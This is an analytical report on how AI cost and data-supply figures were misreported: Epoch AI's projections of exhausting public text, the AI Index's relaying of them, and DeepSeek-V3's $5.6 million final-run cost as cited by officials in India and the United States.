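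Developers' commercial choices can also move the date. They often "overtrain" a model, giving it more text than is efficient for its size, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Overtraining by a factor of 5 means using five times as many tokens per parameter. With the same compute, that takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text. This is close to one year's growth in datasets, so Epoch AI's median moved from 2028 to 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 takes ten times as much text and would have brought the date forward to 2025. Villalobos and colleagues thought that even this could be the most profitable choice, depending on how demand responded to better models. Meta had overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by a factor of 10.

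Fortune's report on the revision confused overtraining with repetition when it described researchers who "overtrain" on the same sources multiple times. Repetition makes the stock of training data last longer, whereas overtraining uses it up sooner.

### What "fully used" means

In Epoch AI's model, developers have fully used the stock of usable public text when a single training dataset is as large as the whole stock. Training doesn't use it up, so they can train the next AI model on the same text, but they can't make the dataset much bigger.

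A simplified version of the scaling laws shows what would follow. A language model's error, L, depends on its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. If D can't grow, a developer can still reduce the error by increasing N, but B/D^β doesn't change and eventually accounts for most of the avoidable error. Villalobos and colleagues found that, with a dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could still deliver gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute before levelling off. At the recent growth rate of 5 times a year, compute takes almost three years to grow a hundredfold.

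"Will We Run Out of Data?" also considered other sources of data. Private messages and closed social media platforms might delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but using them would violate people's privacy and probably bring legal challenges. Paying people to write looked uneconomical, because ten million people typing full-time would produce about 70 trillion words a year at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. The paper considered such synthetic data one of the most promising answers, along with learning from other kinds of data and using text more efficiently. It said progress beyond 2030 would need new innovations, and it expected the search for them to succeed.

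Careless readers are only partly to blame for the deadline reading. The introduction to the full paper argues that public human text "cannot sustain scaling beyond this decade", and the expectation that developers will find other sources comes later. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author, told Fortune there was "a serious bottleneck here". Fortune put the range of dates under the heading "A 2- to 8-year cliff", which keeps both ends of the range but suggests a sudden stop that the paper didn't predict.

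### The AI Index, 2024 to 2026

Many people who cite Epoch AI's numbers find them in the AI Index. In April 2024, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) relayed Epoch's November 2022 projections in its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*. HAI wrote that computer scientists "could deplete the stock of high-quality language data by 2024". It reprinted the full table with its intervals, so a careful reader could find the uncertainty, but the text dated the exhaustion of image data to "the late 2030s to mid-2040s". Those dates are the two median estimates, and the intervals together ran from 2032 to 2062. HAI also left out the 20% forecast and the warning about unrealistic assumptions, and labelled the table "Epoch, 2023", which made the numbers look newer than they were.

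Epoch AI had already changed its mind. Within days of the Index coming out, Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, said that it was preparing a new paper and now believed there would still be enough public data "five or six years from now" (Quach, 2024, *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, Semafor). Its researchers had become less sure that developers needed to use only high-quality text.

Quach's article also shows how much the claim had changed by the time it reached the public. Headlines that week credited a "Stanford study" with predicting that the largest models could run out of new text by the end of the year. They omitted Epoch AI's name and the restriction to high-quality text. The 2022 projection was that other text would run out in 2032 or 2040.

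The forecast date in Stanford HAI's 2024 Index had not been superseded when the Index was published, because the revision did not appear until June 6. Anyone who took the date from the Index after that was using a superseded figure, even though the Index remained the current edition until spring 2025.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) gave the new range correctly, with its 80% confidence, and explained why Epoch AI had changed the estimate. It also told readers that the earlier edition's date no longer held. But it described the new projections as differing "slightly" from the old ones. The median date had moved by four years, though the original forecast had looked less than two years ahead, and the estimated stock of data was thirty times larger.

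The 2025 edition also introduced a new error by presenting several figures, including 510 trillion tokens for the indexed web and 3,100 trillion for the whole web, as estimates of the "total effective stock". Epoch AI had stated that these were raw totals, unadjusted for quality or repetition. A reader who took 3,100 trillion as the usable supply would overestimate it about tenfold, an error in the opposite direction to reading the forecasts as deadlines.

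A year later, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) was more cautious, saying that "under certain assumptions" the depletion date "could fall between 2026 and 2032". That is accurate, though it leaves out the 80% and doesn't explain the assumptions. Just before this projection, Stanford HAI reported that leading AI researchers were claiming the pool of high-quality text had already run out, which they call "peak data". Both claims can be reasonable, since a company may have collected all the good text it can get while Epoch AI's much broader stock is still far from fully used. The report doesn't explain this, so the projection looks like support for the researchers' claim. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* (2026), a policy commentary published the same week, took from the Index a story about "the deepening of a data winter".

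A citation doesn't always show which projection a writer used. Epoch AI posted the 2024 version of its paper on the same preprint page as the 2022 original, so a link in an older document now leads to the 2024 dates. A fact-checker who followed it might wrongly conclude that the writer had misquoted the paper.

### Data as a resource in two government texts

Some official data policies do not depend on Epoch AI's dates. China designated data a "factor of production" in 2020, two years before Epoch AI's first projection. *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a brief by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, describes how Beijing uses data to raise productivity, develop AI and strengthen its intelligence services and military. The commission regards the commercial benefits as only one part of China's rivalry with the United States over data.

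A more recent Chinese policy does address a data shortage, though not of web text. In April 2026, the Chinese government asked for comments on a draft plan to produce more and better datasets for training AI in particular industries, and it released the final plan on June 8. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, translated the draft as *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026). In its introduction, CSET calls data "a growing bottleneck" for Chinese AI, particularly for systems that interact with the physical world, such as robots. Epoch AI's projection would be poor evidence for this, since a robot can lack training data however much text there is on the web.

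Neither case shows an official treating 2026 or 2032 as a deadline. It is unclear how often governments repeated Epoch AI's dates, or whether any government later amended a text that included them.

### What happened when 2026 came

Outsiders can't tell how much of the stock of training data the largest models have used. Stanford HAI noted in 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes for several of their most resource-intensive models. The leading models with known dataset sizes had trained on tens of trillions of tokens. The worked example, which starts with Llama 3's dataset and multiplies its size by 2.5 each year, would have reached nearly 100 trillion tokens by spring 2026.

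Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude models also suggests that demand has grown more slowly than projected. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. By the Chinchilla rule, a training run of that size works best with about 18 trillion tokens. Overtraining by a factor of 10 would raise the figure to about 58 trillion, still well below the lowest estimate of the stock. This check is rough because the rule may not fit how Anthropic builds its models. But if it is roughly right, Anthropic made those models much more capable without needing all the public text.

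Some researchers still find good text scarce. In an April 2026 talk announcement, Kaifeng Lyu of Tsinghua University called high-quality data "the primary bottleneck" in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text (Lyu (2026), in *Scaling Large Language Models*). His group was studying how many times a developer can repeat a dataset before the model starts to memorise it, and whether it helps to rephrase existing text or turn it into questions and answers. Epoch AI had expected developers to try to get more out of the same text, as these methods do.

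Evidence on synthetic data varies by stage of training. Stanford HAI reviewed recent research and found no definitive evidence that synthetic text could fully replace human text in pretraining. Mixing the two sometimes made training five to ten times faster at large scale, but the finished models were no better than those trained on human text alone. Models trained entirely on synthetic text did well mainly when they were small or had a narrow task. An earlier worry was "model collapse", in which models trained on other models' output gradually lose the rarer parts of human language. In experiments that Stanford HAI described in 2025, this didn't happen when synthetic data supplemented real data instead of replacing it.

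Synthetic data has worked much better after pretraining than during it. Stanford HAI cited several 2025 studies in which synthetic data improved fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. If a computer can check the answers, as it often can in mathematics and programming, the model's own attempts provide new training material without anyone writing more text. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that synthetic data worked best in such fields, but they were unsure whether it would help where answers are harder to check. Their projection covered only human text.

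Better data selection has also reduced the need for text. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, removed duplicates, chose their data carefully, and trained on far fewer tokens than other leading models used. Stanford HAI called a 32-billion-parameter version comparable on several benchmarks to Grok 4, which has about 3 trillion parameters. That is somewhat generous, since its chart for the mathematics competition it gave as an example shows 78.1% for Olmo 3 and 92.7% for Grok 4. Still, the result is strong for such a small model, and a projection based on the number of tokens can't account for it.

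The supply of public text is changing too. The marketing firm Graphite estimated that AI had generated more than half of newly published online content since January 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of text includes only human writing, so counting new web pages would overstate how fast that stock grows. Companies have responded partly by paying for access. In May 2025, the New York Times licensed its content to Amazon for training. The deal does not by itself show that text had run out, since a company can also pay for text that is unusually high in quality or legally risky to use without permission.

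## December 2024–2025: What DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure measured

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that it considered comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reported training costs of $5.576 million. The figure covered only chip rental for the final training run. By the end of January 2025, many people were treating it as the whole cost of building a leading AI model, and officials in India and the United States had cited it.

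### How DeepSeek reached the number

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists how many hours DeepSeek's Nvidia H800 chips ran at each stage of training and prices each chip-hour at $2.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts, so that the model can handle them | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
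| Post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 chips, so the whole run would have taken about 57 days.

The number of hours is plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the usual approximation for training compute gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

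That is about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip over the pretraining hours. An H800 can do at most 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for part of the work, so the chips ran at about 23% of that peak. Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15% to 35% of peak when they estimated the cost of other Chinese companies' runs in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

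Some people also doubted that DeepSeek had used H800s. The United States had banned sales of the better-connected H100 to China, which gave DeepSeek a reason to hide any it had. Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, discussed these doubts in *DeepSeek*, his 2025 testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. He cited the analyst Ben Thompson's point that many of DeepSeek's techniques are ideal for chips with slow connections between them, and concluded that a company could train a model like V3 on H800s alone. He added that this didn't show what other chips DeepSeek owned.

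The $2 hourly rate is an assumption. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so it probably never paid that rate, but $2 was a normal market price. At the rates of $1.50 to $3 that Denain and Wu used, the same hours would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million.

### What it leaves out

Immediately after giving the total, DeepSeek wrote that it excluded "costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a model to see how much it contributes. DeepSeek thus disclosed the figure's main limitation, but it also called the $5.576 million its "total training costs", and in the abstract it gave the chip-hours for V3's "full training" without mentioning the exclusion.

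The $5.6 million figure excluded substantial research. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, that a team had taken several months to develop multi-head latent attention, one of V3's main techniques. The technique greatly reduces the memory a model needs while answering.

DeepSeek also trained V3 on answers from a model in its R1 series, the reasoning models that became famous in January 2025. The cost table has no entry for training that model or for collecting and filtering V3's 14.8 trillion tokens of text. OpenAI had paid to produce some of that text. According to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*, DeepSeek's researchers later acknowledged that V3's data included "a significant number" of responses from OpenAI's systems, which they said had come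 in with ordinary web pages.

The $5.6 million figure also excludes staff pay. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek at about 150 employees and repeated an allegation that it offered some candidates more than $1.3 million. Even if average pay was $100,000, a year's pay for all 150 would come to $15 million, nearly three times the price of the final run, though not all of them worked on V3.

The largest omission from the $5.6 million figure is the hardware. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, a group that includes the H800 and H100. DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created it. Patel and colleagues estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost another $944 million, but did not say over what period. Allen, who said their evidence came from anonymous industry sources,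 listed 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s, 30,000 of the weaker H20s and 10,000 older A100s.

SemiAnalysis gave no error range for these estimates. It was most confident of a much lower figure, that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. Even if $1.6 billion is right, it isn't the cost of V3, because the two companies also used the chips for trading, other research and serving customers, and still had them when V3 was finished. Running 50,000 chips for a year provides 438 million chip-hours, and V3's final run would take less than 1% of them.

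### Several correct prices for one model

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, by Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI and Stanford, compares ways of estimating what a model cost to train. The easiest, which DeepSeek used, is to multiply chip-hours by a cloud rental price. This tends to overstate the cost for developers that own their chips, because a rental price includes the cloud company's profit.

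A developer that owns its hardware can instead count the value that the chips lose during the run. Cottier and colleagues assumed that better chips coming onto the market make existing ones lose about 28% of their value each year. The cost of a run is then approximately

V × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

where V is the value of one chip, with its share of the server and network, when the run starts. There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.14 is the yearly fall in value in powers of ten. Electricity comes on top. This amortised cost was on average about half the rental price.

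For a few models, they also estimated the full cost of development. They multiplied the compute of the final run by 1.2 to 4 (90% interval, median 2.2) to allow for experiments and failed attempts, then added the cost of research staff. With share-based pay included, staff made up 29% to 49% of the total. Finally, the cost of buying all the hardware at once indicates what it takes to enter the business.

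The amortised cost of a training run can be much lower than the cost of buying the hardware. For GPT-4, the amortised cost of the final run was $40 million, while buying the hardware would have cost $800 million.

| What the price covers | BLOOM | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run, loss in value of the hardware | $0.8 million | $40 million | about $3 million |
| Final run, at rental prices | $2 million | about $80 million | $5.6 million |
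| All compute for developing the model | $3 million | $90 million | $7 million to $22 million |
| Buying the hardware for the final run | not estimated | $800 million | about $55 million |

Three of the V3 prices are rough calculations. SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion, divided among the 60,000 chips on Allen's list, comes to $27,000 each. At that price, 2,048 chips come to $55 million, and their loss in value under the formula is just under $3 million. Both figures are probably a little low, since the average includes cheaper chips than the H800. The range for all compute is $5.6 million multiplied by 1.2 to 4. GPT-4's rental price is double its amortised cost, in line with the average, while its $90 million for all compute is an amortised cost.

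BLOOM, an open model from 2022, is one of the few cases where outsiders can check the method, because its developers published both the chip-hours and the cost. They reported spending $3 million, including experiments. The final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests it cost about $1.2 million, between the two estimates. In general, Cottier and colleagues expected an amortised estimate to be accurate only within a factor of three or four.

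The relevant price depends on what the buyer wants to do. A cloud customer who wants to repeat a known training recipe needs the rental price, and a government considering building its own cluster needs the purchase price. A government that wants a company able to produce the next V3 would also have to pay for the research, which is much harder to price.

### How much compute goes on experiments

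Epoch AI concluded that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to something other than final training runs. It relied on press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. According to those reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on running models for users. The reports also listed $1 billion for research compute, but OpenAI had spread that cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings research compute to $2 billion and the research and development total to $5 billion.

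It then estimated the cost of the final runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced up to March 2025, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The total was about $500 million, or 9.6% of the $5 billion. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

The investor documents dated from September 2024, so their figures for part of the year were projections. The cost of training GPT-4.5 is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Those ranges put the cost of the run between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Even $1.2 billion is less than a quarter of $5 billion, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures.

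In January 2026, two Chinese AI developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public and had to disclose their spending. Denain and Wu compared that spending with estimates of what the companies' final training runs cost.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
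| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family the share falls to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. The shares also measure spending rather than arithmetic operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so experiments account for less of the computation than of the spending.

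Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final training runs, since these companies can learn from others which ideas work. MiniMax fits this expectation and Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu thought three companies were too few to settle the question.

If the final run accounted for between 10% and 23% of DeepSeek's spending on R&D compute, its $5.6 million cost would imply $25 million to $58 million of such spending, well above the $7 million to $22 million in the table of prices. The lower range comes from a multiplier for the work behind a single model, based mostly on models from 2020 to 2022. The higher range includes research that no released model used. DeepSeek hasn't published enough for anyone to choose between them, and neither range includes staff pay. At MiniMax and Z.ai, staff pay made up 15% and 23% of all expenses in 2025, according to Epoch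 AI's reading of the same disclosures.

The cost of the final run can fall while the total cost of development rises. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. GPT-5's total development probably used more, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### Errors in the corrections

Some people who tried to correct the misreading made mistakes of their own. Patel and colleagues described the $6 million as the cost of pretraining alone, and Allen told Congress that it left out post-training. DeepSeek's table does include post-training, but it cost only $10,000, so the error doesn't affect their arguments. Allen's main point, that DeepSeek's $5 million can't fairly be compared with the hundreds of millions that American firms need to develop a model, was right.

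The technology news site TechSpot made a more serious error when it reported SemiAnalysis's findings. It treated the $5.576 million as a claim about R1, when the figure was the price of V3's final training run. It also contrasted that figure with "true costs" of $1.6 billion, which was an estimate of what two companies had paid for servers. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that DeepSeek had understated the cost of R1 by a factor of almost 300.

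DeepSeek published the $5.6 million figure for V3 in December, when few people outside the field were paying attention. R1 made the company famous a month later, but its paper gave no training cost. Journalists who wanted one found the V3 figure and applied it to R1, which was built on V3.

DeepSeek first gave a cost for R1 in September 2025, in a paper in *Nature*. The figure, $294,000, covered only the late stage of training that turned the existing V3 base model into R1, but TechSpot's headline presented it as the cost of training R1. At $2 an hour, $294,000 pays for 147,000 chip-hours, about a nineteenth of what V3 had taken. Adding V3's $5.6 million gives R1 a final training cost, excluding research, of about $5.9 million, twenty times the number in the headline.

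The new $294,000 figure also weakens a suggestion by Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek left the compute out of the R1 paper to avoid revealing that it had more chips than it admitted. If the figure is right, the final version of that stage needed few chips, though the experiments before it may have needed many more.

### How cheap V3 was

DeepSeek's figure was accurate for what it described, and V3 was cheap by that measure. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), V3 was the best open pretrained model of its time and used a tenth of the compute of the next best, Meta's Llama 3. Patel and colleagues put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tens of millions of dollars.

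Some of the saving came from new techniques and some from ones that American companies already used but hadn't made public, as Allen told Congress. The largest saving probably came from using only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token, which cuts the arithmetic per token by a factor of 18. The model is somewhat less capable than it would be if it used them all, so the real gain is smaller.

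Training costs were falling quickly for everyone. Epoch AI estimates that better techniques and data make a model of given ability three times cheaper to develop each year, and SemiAnalysis used a factor of four. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. If its final run would have cost about $80 million at rental prices, then at these rates of decline a developer could have matched it for $3 million to $6 million by the end of 2024. That is roughly what DeepSeek paid for V3, which it compared with the newer GPT-4o, so V3 looks only somewhat better than the trend. V3 compares more favourably with Llama 3, which Meta released in the same year, because a single year's progress would explain a factor of three or four, not ten.

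V3's final training run was therefore several times cheaper than its closest rivals' runs. People who claimed that DeepSeek had matched American companies for a hundredth or a thousandth of the money were comparing the cost of that run with those companies' whole budgets.

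## 2025: How officials in India and the United States used the DeepSeek figure

On January 28, 2025, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, cited DeepSeek in response to people who questioned the size of his government's AI budget. He described the company's achievement to an audience in the state of Odisha as "$5.5 million and a very very powerful model," according to NDTV's *Union Minister Praises China's DeepSeek AI, Makes An India Comparison*. DeepSeek had reported only the price of renting chips for one training run.

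American officials discussed the same claim that week. President Trump hoped cheaper methods would save American companies money, and his AI adviser called the figure misleading. In April, the chairman of a House committee asked witnesses whether the figure was true.

### A defence of India's AI budget

Vaishnaw was defending the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet had approved in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore, or about $1.25 billion. That money has to cover computing, datasets, fellowships, startups and safety research as well as AI models.

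NDTV thought he was also replying to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On an earlier visit to India, Altman had doubted that an Indian team with $10 million could build a substantial model. He said it was "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI at training such models, but that Indians should try anyway. If DeepSeek had built such a model for $5.5 million, Altman looked wrong.

But the argument was about what a team needs before it can build such a model. A team with $10 million could have paid for V3's final run, but not for the research and hardware that DeepSeek already had. DeepSeek had said in its December report that its cost figure excluded research, and the press had reported this by the day before Vaishnaw spoke. Fortune (2025) quoted the investor Gavin Baker, who wrote that a $6 million run was possible only for a lab that had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars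 on research and had access to much larger clusters. Vaishnaw's remark was therefore already a misreading when he made it, though the mistake was very common that week.

He could still have made a reasonable defence with better numbers. SemiAnalysis's lower estimate of DeepSeek's hardware costs was well over $500 million, and its higher estimate was about $1.6 billion. India's $1.25 billion fell between the two, so it was not obviously too little to support one serious developer. But India planned to divide the money among many projects, which weakens this defence.

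### How "trained on" became "has"

Two days later, Vaishnaw told reporters in New Delhi that the government had lined up 18,693 GPUs, the chips that most developers use to train AI, for Indian researchers and startups. For comparison, he said that DeepSeek had trained its model on 2,000 GPUs and OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 25,000, according to *India's foundation artificial intelligence model in 8-10 months* (Aryan, 2025). The comparison was fair, since DeepSeek had reported using 2,048 chips for V3 and 25,000 was a widely quoted outside estimate for GPT-4, though OpenAI has never published a number.

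The government's press release that evening, the Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025), contains two versions of the comparison. One matches what the minister said, but the other, which appears first, describes India's 18,693 GPUs as "about nine times of what Open Source Model DeepSeek has" and about two-thirds of what ChatGPT has. This second description confuses the number of chips used in one training run with the total number DeepSeek owned.

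On March 6, the IT ministry repeated the wrong version in a backgrounder, *India's AI Revolution* (Press Information Bureau, 2025), which puts India's capacity at nearly nine times that of DeepSeek and about two-thirds of "what ChatGPT operates on". A careful reader of the January release could have spotted the mistake because that release also gave the correct version, which the backgrounder omits.

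The size of the error depends on what India's chips are compared with.

| Compared with | Number of chips | India's 18,693 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3's final training run | 2,048 | 9.1 |
| Hopper-generation chips that SemiAnalysis credited to DeepSeek and High-Flyer | about 50,000 | 0.37 |
| The same, with 10,000 older A100s | about 60,000 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4's training run, as Vaishnaw gave it | 25,000 | 0.75 |
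| GPT-4.5's training run, as Epoch AI estimated it | 40,000 to 100,000 | 0.19 to 0.47 |

Comparing chip counts somewhat understates India's relative computing power. Of the 50,000 Hopper chips, 30,000 were H20s, which Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market and which do only about 15% as much training arithmetic as an H100. DeepSeek's Hopper chips were therefore equivalent to about 24,500 H100s. India's list included 14,376 H100s and H200s, which are about equally fast at this kind of work, plus a few thousand other chips. India therefore had 0.6 to 0.8 times DeepSeek's computing power, depending on how fast the other chips were. The ministry's "nine times" was still too high by a factor of more than ten.

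The ChatGPT comparison also has an arithmetic mistake. The figure of 18,693 is about three-quarters of 25,000, not two-thirds. It would be two-thirds if ChatGPT had needed about 28,000 chips, a number in neither text. The mistake made India look worse, which suggests carelessness more than a wish to exaggerate. The words "operates on" are also wrong, because the 25,000 chips were for training GPT-4 in 2022 and have little to do with how many OpenAI needed to serve ChatGPT's users in 2025.

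The January release isn't consistent about India's own chips either. It lists 12,896 H100s, 1,480 H200s and 7,200 AMD chips, a total of 21,576. It describes the facility as already housing 18,693 GPUs, but elsewhere gives about 10,000 as available. Vaishnaw was more precise on February 7 in *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), a written answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament. He wrote that private bidders had offered the 18,693 GPUs and had installed 14,461 of them. This accurate account, which the ministry produced a month before the backgrounder, did not mention DeepSeek or ChatGPT.

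Evidence that DeepSeek had access to more than 2,048 chips was available before the ministry's press release. In August 2024, a paper on High-Flyer's computing system had described a cluster of 10,000 A100s, which DeepSeek could use. Adding those to the 2,048 chips from V3's run gives at least 12,000, which reduces "nine times" to about one and a half times. SemiAnalysis published its estimate on January 31, a day after the press release but five weeks before the backgrounder. Even without this evidence, DeepSeek's statement that it had trained V3 on 2,048 chips gave no reason to think those were its only chips.

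India could have used DeepSeek's numbers to work out what a training run would cost on its own chips. The government expected high-end chips to cost ₹150 an hour before subsidy. At that price, V3's 2.788 million chip-hours would cost about ₹418 million, or $5 million, of which the 40% subsidy would cover $2 million. India's 18,693 chips were split among ten companies and meant to be shared by many users, so they couldn't all have been used for one run. If they could have, and had worked together as well as DeepSeek's did, the run would have taken six days. Still, the
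calculation is more useful than a ratio of chip counts, because it shows that India could easily have afforded a V3-sized run.

The ministry does not seem to have corrected either text. The website of the government's Principal Scientific Adviser has a copy of the January release, printed in March 2025 or later. It contains both versions of the comparison and no correction. Vaishnaw continued to argue that good engineering could make up for a smaller budget. At the January 30 briefing, he said that India's developers would use "algorithmic efficiency" to build their models faster and at lower cost. DeepSeek was good evidence for that argument, because V3's final run was several times cheaper than its closest rivals'.

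India has since acquired many more chips. In February 2026, Vaishnaw announced that the country would add 20,000 GPUs to the 38,000 it had, according to *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026) from NeGD, the government's e-governance division. By a simple count, India still had fewer than the 50,000 Hopper chips that outsiders had credited to DeepSeek and High-Flyer a year earlier, but the new GPUs would bring its total to 58,000.

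### Trump's hope and Sacks's rebuttal

Trump spoke about DeepSeek on the evening of January 27, 2025, at a dinner for House Republicans at his golf resort in Miami. American technology shares had fallen sharply that day. According to the official transcript, the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025), he promised tariffs on foreign computer chips, praised his repeal of President Biden's AI rules, and then said he had been reading about a Chinese company with a faster and "much less expensive method" of AI. He called this a positive development because American companies would be able to do the same: "instead of spending billions and billions, you'll spend less".

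He gave no dollar figure, and according to the Office of the Federal Register's transcript, he qualified the claim with "if it's true—and nobody really knows if it is". He said only that companies would "hopefully" get the same result for less. The statement was too vague and conditional to count as a misreading, and it was more careful than much of the news coverage. Still, comparing a cheap method with "billions and billions" makes it easy to confuse the cost of one run with a company's whole budget.

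His caveat got less attention than his remark that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry. Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025), published two days later, includes the remark but omits the caveat. It also reports doubts from several senators. Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked, "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" John Cornyn, a Republican, had heard a suggestion that China was lying, but thought it might also have found a technology that needed fewer chips.

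The main problem with the $5.6 million figure was that it covered only the final training run, while developing the model had cost far more. Doubts about DeepSeek's honesty were reasonable but didn't address this problem. DeepSeek was probably telling the truth about the final run, so someone who asked only whether the figure was true might be told yes and still misjudge what the model cost to develop.

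On January 31, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that the $6 million figure was "highly misleading" because it left out hardware and research and "at best describes the cost of the final training run only", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar flags report questioning DeepSeek's cost of developing AI models*. He was right about what the figure covered, but he presented an estimate as a finding when he wrote that a report by the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel "shows" that DeepSeek had spent over $1 billion on its computing cluster. The estimate, from SemiAnalysis, included servers that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer.

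Sacks was answering press reports, so he had no official text to change. His post is still the clearest public explanation of the figure by a member of either government. It came within a week of the figure becoming famous but didn't settle the matter, even in Washington.

Fox Business also quoted Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, who believed that DeepSeek had published the number "specifically to harm U.S. companies". The timing makes this unlikely, since DeepSeek published the figure a month before it drew wide attention.

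### The House hearing of April 8, 2025

More than two months after Sacks's post, a subcommittee of the House Science Committee held a hearing on DeepSeek. Several speakers mentioned the company's low costs in their opening statements. Jay Obernolte, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, countered that a new open model from Google reportedly reached 98% of R1's performance "for just 3% of the cost". He didn't say whether he meant the cost of training a model or the cost of running it, and the two can differ greatly.

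Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the full committee, wanted to separate fact from fiction and asked, "Did DeepSeek develop its models for just $5.6 million?" (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025, *Transcript*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, replied that this was what people believed. He said nobody knew the exact numbers because DeepSeek wouldn't share them, and added, "But yes, that's the estimate." Babin suggested that Thierer couldn't verify the figure, and Thierer agreed.

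Both men were sceptical, but their exchange did not correct the misreading. Babin had asked about the cost of developing "models", while the figure covers only the final training run of one model. DeepSeek had in fact published the chip-hours and hourly price behind the figure, but not its other costs.

Babin then asked Gregory Allen of CSIS about chips, but Allen asked to return to the previous question. He compared DeepSeek to a pharmaceutical company, whose costs in finding a drug include the failed clinical trials as well as the successful one. He believed DeepSeek's claim that the successful training run had cost $5.6 million, but estimated that the infrastructure and the experiments leading up to it had cost "hundreds of millions or billions of dollars".

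The analogy is good for the experiments but works less well for the hardware, because a drug company can't get back the money it spent on a failed trial, whereas DeepSeek could reuse its chips for the next model. Allen's estimate is also plausible only if it includes the hardware, since the rough calculations based on other companies' spending put DeepSeek's research and development compute at no more than about $58 million.

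Babin said "Okay" and returned to his question about chips. The transcript contains Thierer's "yes" and, a few lines later, Allen's explanation of why it was misleading. Anyone who quotes only Thierer's answer can cite congressional testimony for the claim that DeepSeek developed its models for $5.6 million.

Another witness, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, told the subcommittee that Washington's first reaction to DeepSeek had relied on the company's own analysis of its capabilities. He proposed a team of technical experts, perhaps at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to assess Chinese models and chips before they came out. Such a team could also have explained the cost figure to members of Congress in January.

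### The House China committee's bigger numbers

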